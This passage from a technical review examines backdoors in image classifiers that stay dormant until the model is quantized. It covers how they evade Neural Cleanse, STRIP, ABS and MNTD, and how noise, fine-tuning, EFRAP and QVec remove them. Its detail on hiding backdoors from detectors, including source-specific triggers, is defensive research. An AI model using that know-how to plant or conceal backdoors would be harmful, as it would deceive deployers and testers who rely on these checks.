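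The supplement's other networks mostly fit as well:

| Network | Ordinary 8-bit conversion | OCS, 8 bits | ACIQ, 8 bits | OMSE, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 95.9% | 90.9% | 10.2% | 82.3% |
| VGG16 | 30.8% | 29.8% | 32.5% | 85.6% |
| ResNet18 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 12.0% | 97.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 96.6% | not reported | 5.5% | 92.0% |

With ACIQ, all four success rates stayed close to their full-precision levels. At 4 bits, the backdoor's success rate was 96.4% in VGG16, 33.7% in AlexNet and 0.0% in MobileNetV2.

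The OMSE result has no comparable explanation. According to the main text, OMSE's effect depends heavily on the configuration, and the backdoor's success rate rises from 25% to 88% when the deployer turns off activation clipping. Hong and colleagues infer that the backdoor may rely on unusually large activations. The supplement's 97.7% could come from a run without clipping, but the supplement doesn't specify this. On VGG16, the backdoor had mostly failed to activate under ordinary 8-bit conversion. OMSE unexpectedly raised its success rate to 85.6%, even though the method is intended to reduce quantization error.

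A deployer therefore can't rely on ACIQ or OMSE for protection. The OCS results consistently show almost no protection at 8 bits, as one would expect from an attack that plants no outliers in the weights. OCS is hardly a realistic choice at 4 bits, since it cut the accuracy of a clean ResNet18 to 36.7%.

ACIQ matters more at 4 bits because a clean ResNet18 quantized with it kept 91.5% accuracy, which is enough to deploy. The backdoor still worked in that setting, on 74.4% of marked images in one account and 96.0% in the other. Better quantizers can therefore help the attacker by making lower bit widths accurate enough for deployers to use.

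Hong and colleagues also tested a method that uses the Hessian to limit the damage from rounding and can keep 4-bit CIFAR-10 networks at about 93% accuracy. In their introduction, they say this method offers some resilience, but they conclude from their experiment that it offers none. A ResNet they had attacked to make it lose accuracy scored only 9% at 4 bits with this method. They didn't report results for the method against a backdoor.

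### Tested and untested choices

A deployer who prunes can also choose how to rank filters for removal. Tian and colleagues prepared their pruning attack for a tool that ranks filters by the sum of their absolute weights, and report that it remained very effective against a tool that uses the square root of the sum of squared weights. This is a mild test, because filters that are small by one measure are usually small by the other.

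| Deployer's choice | Effect on the backdoor in tests | What the tests left out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration images similar to the training set | Little change in most settings; 60.4% in the worst | Both attacks with the same converter | Tian and colleagues, Ma and colleagues |
| Dissimilar calibration images | Joint training: averages from 56.5% to 99.8%; two stages: 100% | More than one network for the two-stage attack | Tian and colleagues, Ma and colleagues |
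| 16-bit activations or dynamic range quantization | At least 99.38% | Float-16 quantization | Ma and colleagues |
| PyTorch back end | 99.51% and 99.52% | Networks other than VGG16 on CIFAR-10 | Ma and colleagues |
| Per-layer or per-channel scales | No direct test; the attack on accuracy often failed to transfer from per-layer to per-channel scales at 8 bits | Backdoors, with all other settings held constant | Hong and colleagues |
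| OCS | Almost no protection at 8 bits | MobileNetV2 | Hong and colleagues |
| ACIQ or OMSE | Contradictory results at 8 bits | OMSE at 4 bits; attacks by other groups | Hong and colleagues |
| Hessian-based quantization | No direct test; the attack on accuracy survived at 4 bits | Backdoors | Hong and colleagues |
| Another rule for ranking filters when pruning | Still very effective | Rules that rank filters very differently | Tian and colleagues |

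## Could the backdoor detectors of the time find it?

The attack is pointless if a detector can find the dormant backdoor in the full-precision model. Tian and colleagues and Ma and colleagues ran leading detectors on their attacked networks, but Hong and colleagues did not. The detectors missed the backdoor in most of the full-precision models and flagged it in some. Quantization often made the backdoor detectable, though not reliably, so a clean result is only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

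### How the four detectors work

Neural Cleanse treats a backdoor as a shortcut into one class. For each class in turn, it uses gradients to search for the smallest pattern that sends every image to that class. The pattern for the target class should be much smaller than the others, because the attacker has trained the network to respond to a small trigger. An anomaly index measures how far the size $m_c$ of one class's pattern lies from the median:

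$$\text{index}_c = \frac{|m_c - \mathrm{median}(m)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}(m)}$$

MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median, and the constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. An unusually small pattern with an index above 2 counts as a backdoor. In a CIFAR-10 network with an ordinary backdoor, Pandey and Ye found a pattern size of 215.6 for the target class, a median of 282.1 and a MAD of 15.4, which gives an index of about 2.9. The method needs gradients and a small trigger that works on images of every class.

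STRIP examines images instead of networks. It makes copies of an incoming image, for example 20, and distorts each one heavily, usually by blending it with another picture. Copies of a clean image tend to get different labels, while copies of an image with the trigger still get the target label. STRIP measures this variation with entropy, which is zero if all 20 copies get the same label and 2 bits if they spread evenly over four classes. It can detect the backdoor only if the trigger overpowers whatever else is in the image and someone presents an image that contains the trigger.

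ABS changes the activation of one neuron at a time and looks for neurons that push the output towards a particular class. It then reconstructs a trigger from the suspicious neurons and measures how often that trigger works. Ma and colleagues used the standard threshold, a success rate of 88%. ABS depends on one or a few neurons producing most of the backdoor's effect.

MNTD is a classifier trained to tell networks with backdoors from clean ones. The tester trains many "shadow" networks of both kinds, feeds them the same images, and trains MNTD on their output scores. MNTD has the best chance of the four detectors of detecting a dormant backdoor because it doesn't have to find the trigger. The other three look for a response to the trigger, which the full-precision model doesn't show. However, MNTD works only if the suspect network's outputs differ from a clean network's in roughly the same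 way as those of the backdoored shadow networks.

### Scores for the full-precision models

Tian and colleagues tested MNTD and Neural Cleanse. For each combination of network and dataset, they trained 4,096 shadow networks, half of them with ordinary backdoors, and five MNTD classifiers. They compared five attacked networks with ten clean ones. The detection score, AUC, is the share of pairs of one attacked and one clean network in which the detector rates the attacked one as more suspicious. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

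They scored Neural Cleanse the same way, using each network's highest anomaly index, because the usual threshold of 2 raised too many false alarms, flagging six of ten clean MobileNets trained on GTSRB. The table covers the quantization attacks.

| Dataset and network | MNTD: ordinary backdoor | MNTD: standard attack | MNTD: distilled attack | Neural Cleanse: ordinary backdoor | Neural Cleanse: standard attack | Neural Cleanse: distilled attack |
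|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| GTSRB, MobileNet | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

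Neural Cleanse detected ordinary backdoors well but dormant ones poorly. If the tester accepted false alarms on 10% of clean networks, it caught 30% of the networks with the standard attack and 17% of those with the distilled attack. Even these detections were mostly accidental, as the search had flagged some networks because of patterns unrelated to the backdoor. When Tian and colleagues used only the index of the true target class, no score for the quantization attacks exceeded 0.36, and all six scores on GTSRB were zero.

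MNTD did better on CIFAR-10. With the same limit on false alarms, it flagged on average 56% of networks with the standard attack and 48% with the distilled attack, compared with 73% of networks with ordinary backdoors. A repository that ran MNTD would have stopped about half of the uploads carrying either quantization attack. Tian and colleagues concede that both attacks were relatively detectable on CIFAR-10 and leave the problem to future work.

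Distillation, which trains the full-precision model to imitate a clean one, was meant to solve this problem. It helped the pruning attacks on CIFAR-10, cutting MNTD's detection rate from 66% to 38%. For the quantization attacks, it lowered MNTD's score on VGG-16 but slightly raised it on the other two networks. The VGG-16 scores mean little because MNTD hardly recognised ordinary backdoors in that network. Tian and colleagues tried several settings but could not get MNTD's classifier to train properly.

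All these detection rates are rough because each setting had only five attacked networks, so one network changes the rate by 20 percentage points. The five MNTD classifiers also often disagreed. For the standard attack on VGG-16, their scores had a standard deviation of 0.28.

### Networks that looked too clean

The strangest results are MNTD's scores for the standard attack on GTSRB. A score of 0.05 is far worse than guessing, because it means MNTD rated the attacked network less suspicious than the clean one in 95% of pairs. Reversing its ratings would have given a score of 0.95, which is higher than MNTD achieved on ordinary backdoors in the same kind of network.

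Tian and colleagues suspected that MNTD was reacting to the simulated compression in the attacker's training. To check, they trained clean networks with the attack's loss, minus the terms for marked images. On GTSRB, these networks also scored far below 0.5 against normally trained ones. MNTD had apparently learned to associate some side effect of compression training with clean networks. A similar check on Neural Cleanse also produced extremely low scores.

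A reversed detector would therefore be a poor defence. It would flag models from honest developers who had used quantization-aware training, and on CIFAR-10 it would make detection worse. Adding networks trained for compression to the shadow set seems more sensible, since MNTD could then learn that this side effect doesn't indicate whether a network has a backdoor.

In the same check on CIFAR-10, clean networks trained for compression scored about 0.5, so compression training alone doesn't explain why MNTD flagged so many attacked networks. The detector probably picked up some trace of the hidden backdoor.

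Distillation backfired on GTSRB, where it raised MNTD's scores to between 0.59 and 0.70. The check also suggests that this happened because imitating a clean network removes some of the side effect that had given the standard attack such low scores. An attacker would do better with the standard attack there, at least until testers learned to look for unusually low scores.

### The two-stage attack under Neural Cleanse

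Ma and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their nine networks at three points: after the first training stage, when the backdoor was still active at full precision; after the second stage, when it was dormant; and after quantization. The target class was always class 0. An anomaly index above 2 counts as a detection.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary backdoor, full precision | Dormant backdoor, full precision | Active backdoor, 8 bits |
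|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG16 | 4.6 | 1.66 | 2.72 |
| MNIST, ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| MNIST, ResNet50 | 20.7 | 56.9 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 3.47 | 1.07 | 3.21 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 3.94 | 1.16 | 3.11 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 1.08 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| GTSRB, VGG16 | 3.23 | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| GTSRB, ResNet18 | 3.21 | 1.73 | 3.25 |
| GTSRB, ResNet50 | 1.24 | 1.42 | 1.09 |

Neural Cleanse missed eight of the nine dormant backdoors. The exception, ResNet50 on MNIST, had a very high anomaly index of 56.9, but Neural Cleanse identified classes 8 and 4 as the targets. It had also identified four classes in the version with the ordinary backdoor, so it seems to have malfunctioned on this network.

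Passing Neural Cleanse is informative only where it could find the ordinary backdoor. It missed three ordinary backdoors completely, two of them in ResNet50. The five useful comparisons are VGG16 on all three datasets and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. In all five, the index was above 3 while the backdoor was active and below 2 once it was dormant. This is good evidence that the second stage of training hides the backdoor from Neural Cleanse.

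The other detectors add little evidence. STRIP could not separate marked images from clean ones in the full-precision models because the trigger no longer changed the labels. Li and colleagues likewise say the attack passes detection because the backdoor is inactive at full precision. ABS and MNTD also missed the dormant backdoors, but in these tests they missed ordinary ones too.

### Does detection work again after quantization?

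Neural Cleanse regained its ability to detect the backdoor in four of the five useful cases. It missed the one in VGG16 on GTSRB, which worked on 98.79% of marked images but had an anomaly index of only 1.01. The paper's text lists a different set of detected networks that includes two ResNet50s, but its table gives both an index of about 1.

When Neural Cleanse detected the quantized backdoor, the pattern it reconstructed closely resembled the real white square. It sometimes did so even when the index stayed below 2, so a tester who looked at the patterns might catch backdoors with an index too low for detection. In the VGG16 attacked for PyTorch Mobile, the index rose from 1.24 at full precision to 2.57 with one back end and 3.32 with the other, both high enough for detection.

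STRIP was more reliable. In the quantized ResNet50 for CIFAR-10, whose backdoor Neural Cleanse had missed, marked images again had much lower entropy than clean ones. Ma and colleagues report the same tendency in their other networks, and STRIP also worked on the PyTorch version. It needs only the network's predictions, not gradients, so a deployer can run it on the quantized model. However, it requires 20 extra classifications per image, which is a lot for a small device, and a deployer who has never seen the trigger will get a warning only when an attacker uses it.

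ABS failed on the quantized models. Ma and colleagues ran it through their floating-point emulator on 20 attacked VGG16 networks for each dataset, and the scores stayed below the threshold. They suggest that 8-bit activations often reach the limit of their range, which would make harmless neurons look like backdoor neurons. This may contribute, but ABS had already failed on the ordinary backdoors at full precision. In their experience, it works only if the attacker poisons a very large share of the training data, such as half. They had poisoned 1.5%, which was enough for an attack success rate near 100%.

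The two groups disagree most sharply about MNTD. Tian and colleagues applied it to quantized networks with the distilled attack on CIFAR-10.

| Network | MNTD score, full precision | MNTD score, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| MobileNet | 0.87 | 1.00 |

Ma and colleagues, by contrast, measured 0.50 for dormant backdoors and 0.47 for quantized ones, no better than guessing. They attribute this to the quantized model's integer outputs, but their data don't support that. Quantization hardly changed the median suspicion scores that the five MNTD classifiers gave the attacked networks. One median went from 13.27 to 13.37 and another from 4.87 to 4.75. Even before quantization, MNTD classified nearly every network as backdoored, including the clean ones.

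The choice of network is a more likely explanation for at least part of the disagreement. Ma and colleagues ran this comparison on VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, the combination on which Tian's classifier had trained badly. But the choice of network can't explain all of the disagreement, because Tian's classifier still reached 0.89 on the quantized VGG-16.

The 0.99 for ResNet-18 is also odd. One of the five attacked ResNet-18 networks in the preprint apparently had almost no working backdoor after quantization. If MNTD had ranked that network as cleaner than all ten clean ones, the score could not have exceeded 0.80. So if these were the same five networks, MNTD flagged the failed one as well. It may respond to traces of the attack other than a working backdoor, which would be useful to a tester but would not show whether the device is vulnerable.

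Tian and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on pruned networks, which remain in floating point, but not on quantized ones, because rounding blocks the gradients it needs. The detector scored at least 0.80 on ResNet-18 and MobileNet. On VGG-16, it scored 0.78 when the attacker knew the pruning rate, but only 0.18 when the attacker had prepared for a range of rates.

### A trigger that works only on cars

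All these tests used a small white square that works on every image, which is the easiest kind of trigger to detect. Ma and colleagues also tried a source-specific trigger, which works only on images from one chosen class. They trained a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 to classify cars as aeroplanes when the square was present. Images of other classes with the square kept their correct labels during training, so the network learned to ignore the square on everything except cars.

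The two-stage attack worked as well as before. Its success rate was 0.60% at full precision and 97.50% after quantization, and clean accuracy stayed above 93%. None of the four detectors found it in either version.

| Measure | Needed for detection | Clean network | Ordinary source-specific backdoor | Dormant, full precision | Active, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, anomaly index | above 2 | 1.32 | 0.97 | 1.73 | 0.96 |
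| ABS, success of reconstructed trigger | above 88% | 53.41% | 56.74% | 50.36% | 53.69% |
| MNTD, average score | close to 100% | 50.17% | 53.87% | 51.95% | 53.08% |

STRIP failed too, because the entropies of marked and clean images overlapped heavily. Neural Cleanse and STRIP both rely on a trigger overpowering the rest of the image, but this trigger works only if the rest of the image shows a car. If STRIP blends a marked car with a picture of a frog, the blended image may no longer look enough like a car for the trigger to work.

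The table also shows that the four detectors missed the same backdoor when it was active at full precision, so quantization doesn't explain their failure here. An ordinary source-specific backdoor would also pass these detectors, which gives an attacker who uses this kind of trigger less need to keep the backdoor dormant. Dormancy would still protect against a tester who knew the trigger or used a better detector. A source-specific trigger also limits the attacker to causing one kind of mistake.

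### When the detector itself breaks

Pandey and Ye tried five defences on ordinary backdoors, and all five failed after 8-bit conversion. The details of the experiment suggest that this is a more limited problem for the advice to test the quantized model than it first seems.

Four of the defences found nothing even at full precision, so quantization can't have made them worse. They were STRIP, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures (which both look for unusual groups of activations), and a check for neurons that stay inactive on clean images, adapted from the repair method Fine-Pruning. Pandey and Ye suggest that the standard settings didn't suit their networks. But according to their published protocol, they also gave each defence only clean images. The two activation methods search for poisoned images within a dataset, and STRIP searches for marked inputs, so with clean data they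 would have nothing to find.

The only real test used Neural Cleanse, and its 8-bit result on CIFAR-10 was odd. The pattern size was 27.9 for every class, so the median absolute deviation was zero. Pandey and Ye explain that quantization creates flat regions and jumps in the loss, which make the search end in the same poor solution for each class.

A simpler explanation is that the search received no information about the classes, because PyTorch's 8-bit layers don't support gradient computation. Without a gradient from the classification loss, only the penalty that shrinks the pattern would influence it, and that penalty is the same for every class. The conversion probably changed only the network's final layer, and accuracy (90.8%) and attack success (99.8%) were identical before and after it. It seems more likely that the software stopped the search from working than that such a small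 change hid the backdoor from a working search.

The 4-bit results support this, because in that test the computation stayed in floating point, so gradients could pass. On GTSRB, the quantized network kept 95.6% accuracy, and Neural Cleanse found the backdoor. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor on CIFAR-10, but accuracy there had fallen from 90.8% to 52.7%, so nobody would have deployed that network. Neural Cleanse's patterns there at least differed from class to class, but the target class did not stand out. The target's pattern size was 222.9, close to the median of 246.1, and at least one harmless class had a smaller pattern, at 189.5.

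Neural Cleanse would have reported the 8-bit network as clean whether or not it contained a backdoor, so a deployer could have mistaken the detector's failure for evidence that the network was safe. A tester should therefore first check that the detector can find a known backdoor in a quantized network. Identical pattern sizes for all classes are also an obvious warning sign that the detector isn't working.

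### Which version should be tested?

Pandey and Ye recommend running the detectors before quantization and validating them on the exact configuration that will be deployed. The first is good advice for ordinary backdoors, which existing tools find most easily at full precision. But testing only the full-precision model can miss a backdoor that stays dormant until quantization, so a careful tester has to inspect both versions.

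They also suggest watching for unexpected changes in a model's behaviour after quantization, which might reveal that a dormant backdoor has become active. This is unlikely to work against the attacks described here, which hardly change the model's predictions for ordinary images.

Tian and colleagues compare the attack to "time-of-check, time-of-use", an old class of security flaw in which a program checks something and an attacker changes it before the program uses it. Here the deployer makes the change, by compressing the model after someone has approved it. They recommend testing the compressed model, as do Ma and colleagues. The evidence supports this advice when the trigger is a white square that works on every image. MNTD's scores rose on all three quantized networks that Tian and colleagues tested, STRIP worked again, and Neural Cleanse did so in four of five useful cases.

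The gradient problem seems solvable. Tian and colleagues suggest using the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the rounding, although they didn't test this. It may be even easier for a tester to search a copy of the model whose weights are rounded as the converter would round them and whose activations stay in floating point. The weights are fixed during the search for a trigger, so rounding them doesn't block the gradient with respect to the image. Only rounding the activations does. The hidden backdoor should be active in this copy, since Tian's attack trains against a copy of the same kind.

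The computation required is a bigger obstacle. MNTD requires thousands of shadow networks for each combination of network and dataset, and Neural Cleanse has to run a separate search for every class. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that many deployers lack the resources for this and propose that the distributor test each model in a range of compressed forms. The distributor would publish a list of the forms tested, and deployers who used only those forms could rely on the results. This assigns the testing to the party with the expertise, but the distributor still has to predict the deployers' settings, and both sides have to keep up with new attacks.

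Even a thorough test of the compressed model can only find backdoors that the detector was designed to find. The source-specific trigger evaded all four tools after quantization. In the journal version of their paper, Tian and colleagues also report that an attacker can borrow techniques from other backdoor research to make the compressed model undetectable to specific defences. Testing the quantized model prevents the attacker from benefiting from the backdoor's dormancy before quantization, but the deployer still faces the same problem as with any other untrusted network.

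## What removes the hidden backdoor?

A deployer can often remove a dormant backdoor by changing the weights slightly before conversion or by rounding some of them the other way. How well this works depends on how the attacker trained the network. Two groups tested random noise, the simplest remedy, and reached opposite conclusions.

### Random noise

Ma and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the full-precision weights of an attacked ResNet50 and an attacked VGG16 for CIFAR-10, then quantized both networks. A little noise broke the backdoor and barely changed accuracy. Almost no rounded weight changed by more than 1, so a weight that had rounded to 54 might now round to 53 or 55. They recommend the method because it needs no training.

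Adding noise to the weights before rounding can keep the backdoor from activating. In the neuron with 100 weights, every weight lies close to a midpoint between grid values, so noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of a grid step pushes about 46% of them across the midpoint. The trigger's output after rounding then falls from 5.0 to about 0.4, which is too low to activate the backdoor.

With more noise, the attack's success rate rose again before falling along with accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that at this level the full-precision model also began to respond to the trigger. The noise probably disrupts the finely balanced changes that the second training stage made to hide the backdoor, while the ordinary backdoor from the first stage survives. Ma and colleagues explain that the noise cancels the second stage, but random noise has no preferred direction, so it can't reverse that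 stage's changes one by one.

Hong and colleagues added noise of the same magnitude as 8-bit or 4-bit rounding error to a ResNet18 they had backdoored. The backdoor still succeeded about 98 to 99% of the time after quantization, averaged over ten runs.

The amount of noise can't fully explain the disagreement. Noise with the same standard deviation as rounding error changes the integer for roughly 23% of evenly spread weights, which is a considerable disturbance to the rounding. It also restored accuracy to 92.0% in the 8-bit version of a network that Hong's group had attacked to make it lose accuracy. Bit width doesn't explain the disagreement either, since the two groups disagree at 8 bits.

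The best evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who tested the same noise against two attacks on the same types of network. One was the attack by Hong and colleagues. The other, from *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024), was designed for language models, and it plants and then hides a backdoor in much the same way as the two-stage attack. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after quantization for each standard deviation of the noise.

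| Network and bits | Attack | No noise | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 8 bits | Egashira and colleagues | 97.49% | 7.92% | 6.77% | 43.07% |
| ResNet-18, 8 bits | Hong and colleagues | 98.24% | 98.18% | 65.32% | 25.61% |
| VGG13, 8 bits | Egashira and colleagues | 97.02% | 13.36% | 8.56% | 2.47% |
| VGG13, 8 bits | Hong and colleagues | 96.62% | 96.18% | 46.87% | 73.90% |
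| ResNet-18, 4 bits | Egashira and colleagues | 97.47% | 93.46% | 31.37% | 67.73% |
| ResNet-18, 4 bits | Hong and colleagues | 97.52% | 97.16% | 96.56% | 97.33% |

At 8 bits, the smallest noise nearly removed the staged backdoor but had almost no effect on the jointly trained one. The staged attack on ResNet-18 also shows the rebound that Ma and colleagues saw. The training method therefore explains most of the conflict, though the amount of noise matters too. Hong and colleagues tested only one noise level for each bit width, and stronger noise would probably have weakened their 8-bit backdoor. At 4 bits, the same noise has less effect because the quantization steps are much larger.

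One exception to this pattern is an 8-bit ResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet, where noise of 0.001 cut the success rate of Hong's attack to 4.86% but that of the staged attack only to 28.00%.

One plausible reason for the difference is that the staged attacks preserve one particular set of integers, while Hong and colleagues train for several grids at once. Their backdoor has to work with several patterns of rounding error, which may also make it tolerate random changes. Repeating the test on the attack by Tian and colleagues, which uses joint training for a single bit width, would help check this explanation.

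Noise is also hard to use safely. A deployer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack's success rate, and so can't tell whether the noise is too weak or so strong that the success rate rebounds. Yang and colleagues knew the success rate when they chose the best of three noise levels for their main comparison, but a real deployer wouldn't.

### Fine-tuning

Hong and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning. When they retrained all layers of the attacked ResNet18 on a small part of the training data, the backdoor's success rate fell to 11.0% at 8 bits and 10.3% at 4 bits, about what a clean network would score by their measure. They suggest that the attack leaves the network in an unstable region of the loss, and that ordinary training moves it out.

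Hong's group doubts that retraining helps many users, because it requires data and computing power, and someone who has both could train a low-precision network without downloading one. That argument is convincing for very large models but weaker for the classifiers in these experiments. In a later test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned with 5% of the training images for 50 epochs. For CIFAR-10, this equals 2.5 passes through the full training set, compared with the 200 Hong's group used to train a network from scratch. The 2,500 correctly labelled images may be harder to obtain than the computing power.

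More seriously, fine-tuning doesn't work on every attack. Li and colleagues reran three of the 2021 attacks on ResNet-18 and tried five existing backdoor defences on the full-precision models before quantizing them. Each cell below shows clean accuracy followed by attack success rate for CIFAR-10 at 8 bits.

| Defence | Tian and colleagues' attack | Hong and colleagues' attack | Ma and colleagues' attack |
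|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.59%, 99.87% | 91.72%, 99.16% | 85.16%, 99.11% |
| Fine-tuning | 90.59%, 1.72% | 93.86%, 3.09% | 85.29%, 98.97% |
| Fine-pruning (removes rarely active neurons, then fine-tunes) | 89.20%, 99.86% | 91.21%, 99.08% | 86.00%, 92.60% |
| MCR (searches between the original and fine-tuned weights) | 91.80%, 1.42% | 92.33%, 2.90% | 85.34%, 78.14% |
| NAD (uses a fine-tuned copy as a teacher) | 90.82%, 0.68% | 93.71%, 2.67% | 39.74%, 6.57% |
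| I-BAU (searches for trigger-like patterns and unlearns them) | 90.77%, 1.42% | 92.62%, 0.45% | 83.48%, 37.30% |

Fine-tuning removed two of the backdoors but had almost no effect on the two-stage attack. It also failed against Tian and colleagues' attack in one setting, Tiny ImageNet at 4 bits, where the attack's success rate was still 94.44%. Error-reducing quantizers were no more consistent than fine-tuning.

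Noise therefore works best on staged attacks and poorly on Hong's, while fine-tuning removes Hong's backdoor but not the two-stage one. Li and colleagues attribute the failures of existing defences to the backdoor's dormancy, which leaves nothing for them to detect in the full-precision model. But all three backdoors were dormant, so dormancy doesn't explain why only one resisted fine-tuning.

### Could other groups reproduce the attacks?

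Li and colleagues' reruns also provide an independent check on the original results. Without a defence, all three attacks worked on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, at 8 and 4 bits, with average success rates between 96.37% and 100%. They ran each experiment at least three times, and the results usually varied by less than two percentage points, whereas Tian and colleagues' results for their distilled attack varied widely on the same type of network.

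The two-stage attack was harder to reproduce without losing accuracy. After more than five attempts, Li and colleagues' full-precision ResNet-18 reached only 86.43% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where Ma and colleagues report 93.93%. On Tiny ImageNet, the attacked network scored 35.5%, against about 58% for a clean one, so few people would choose to deploy it. Extending the first stage from 100 to 400 epochs raised these figures to about 93% and 58.5%. The shorter training may not be the only cause of the low accuracy, because Li's group also used different learning rates, including one ten times higher in the second stage.

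Yang and colleagues reproduced Hong's attack on several networks. On CIFAR-10, the attack had a 96.62% success rate against an 8-bit VGG13, so the original failure on the similar VGG16 looks more like a bad run than a general weakness. However, they could not train an attacked VGG13 to reasonable accuracy on Tiny ImageNet.

### Learning which way to round

EFRAP turns the rounding-reversal experiment by Li and colleagues into a practical defence. To avoid damaging accuracy, it learns a direction for each weight:

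1. It computes the usual scale factor for each layer and records which way nearest rounding would send each weight and how large the error would be.
2. It gives each weight $i$ an adjustable number $c_i$ between 0 (round down) and 1 (round up). This starts at the weight's position between the two grid points.
3. It passes clean images through a layer and adjusts the values of $c_i$ to reduce a loss with three terms.
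4. When the layer settles, it rounds up every weight with $c_i$ above 0.5, rounds down the others, and moves to the next layer.

The loss for a layer is:

$$L = \sum_i e_i\,\ell(c_i,\,1-r_i) \;+\; \lVert Wx - \hat{W}x \rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_i \Big(1 - 4\big(c_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2\Big)$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if nearest rounding would round the weight up and 0 if down, and $e_i$ is the size of the rounding error. The cross-entropy $\ell$ pushes each $c_i$ towards the opposite rounding direction, more strongly when the error is larger. The middle term compares the layer's outputs for an input $x$ under the original weights $W$ and the rounded weights $\hat{W}$. The last term pushes each $c_i$ towards 0 or 1.

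On the 8-bit grid with a step of 0.005, the weight of 0.233 lies 0.6 of the way from 0.230 to 0.235, so $c$ starts at 0.6 and nearest rounding would round the weight up. EFRAP pushes it toward rounding down, in proportion to its error of 0.002. A weight of 0.2349 has an error of only 0.0001, so its push is one-twentieth as strong. Reversing the rounding of 0.233 increases its error from 0.002 to 0.003, while reversing that of 0.2349 would increase its error from 0.0001 to 0.0049. Reversing the rounding therefore adds the least error for the weights that matter most to the backdoor.

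The middle term prevents reversals that would disturb the layer too much. Li and colleagues took it from earlier work on accurate rounding by Nagel and colleagues, who derived it by approximating how rounding changes the network's loss. The term needs no labels, and it may also work against the backdoor directly, because it copies the outputs of the full-precision model, which behaves correctly even when the trigger is present.

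EFRAP used 1% of the training images, 500 for CIFAR-10. Quantizing a ResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet took about 7 minutes on one graphics card. The table shows the attack success rates before and after EFRAP.

| Dataset and bits | Tian and colleagues' attack | Hong and colleagues' attack | Ma and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 bits | 99.87%, 1.13% | 99.16%, 0.99% | 99.11%, 2.38% |
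| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 99.49%, 2.83% | 100%, 2.10% | 96.74%, 2.33% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 8 bits | 99.75%, 0.50% | 99.25%, 4.25% | 96.84%, 0.86% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 4 bits | 98.34%, 2.41% | 98.68%, 1.73% | 96.37%, 0.62% |

Clean accuracy rose in all twelve settings, by more than 10 points in two of the 4-bit ones. Li and colleagues suggest that removing the backdoor frees capacity for the main task. A simpler explanation is that learned rounding is usually more accurate than nearest rounding, with or without a backdoor. Applying EFRAP to clean networks would show how much of the gain comes from rounding alone.

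The CIFAR-10 results for the two-stage attack come from the network with poor accuracy. On the better-trained version, EFRAP left the attack with a 7.28% success rate at 8 bits and lowered accuracy from 92.49% to 90.49%. At 4 bits, it reduced the success rate to 0.64% without lowering accuracy.

It's less clear which part of EFRAP removes the backdoor. When Li and colleagues pushed every weight equally, regardless of its error, the 8-bit attack success rate was 2.99%, only slightly above the full method's 2.38%. They don't report a test of output matching alone. If output matching were enough, an ordinary rounding method that preserves accuracy would already be a defence.

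Yang and colleagues, who were presenting a competing method, got less consistent results from EFRAP. When they reran it on CIFAR-10 models they had attacked with Hong's method, the attack still succeeded 23.90% of the time on a ResNet-18 and 47.48% on a VGG13. On a 4-bit MobileNetV2 for Tiny ImageNet, the staged attack still succeeded 38.62% of the time after EFRAP, which also cut accuracy from 32.58% to 19.52%.

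### Attacks that anticipate EFRAP

An attacker who knows about EFRAP can try to prepare for it by training a backdoor that works under both normal and fully reversed rounding. Li and colleagues ran EFRAP on their ResNet-18 with such a backdoor. The attack's success rate fell to 1.74% at 8 bits and 1.12% at 4 bits, and accuracy stayed above 92%. EFRAP usually reverses the rounding of 1% to 40% of the weights in a layer, so the result matches neither of the patterns the attacker trained for.

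They then tried two harder attacks. One reversed random weights at every training step. The other ran EFRAP during training so that the backdoor could adapt to it. Running EFRAP at every step would have taken about 190 days on one graphics card, so they ran a shortened version every 50 steps. Either EFRAP still removed the backdoor or the network's accuracy collapsed, usually to below 20%.

These failures are encouraging, but the most relevant attack was only an approximation. An attacker who could imitate EFRAP with less compute, or who had many graphics cards, might do better.

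### Subtracting the change

QVec, which Yang and colleagues published in June 2026, is much simpler. It treats the change that quantization makes to the weights as a direction that leads from harmless to malicious behaviour, and moves the weights the opposite way before conversion:

$$\delta = Q(W) - W, \qquad W' = W - \alpha\,\delta$$

Here $Q(W)$ is the set of weights after rounding and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The deployer then quantizes $W'$ as usual. For the weight of 0.233, which rounds to 0.235, $\delta$ is 0.002. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the corrected weight is 0.232, which rounds down to 0.230.

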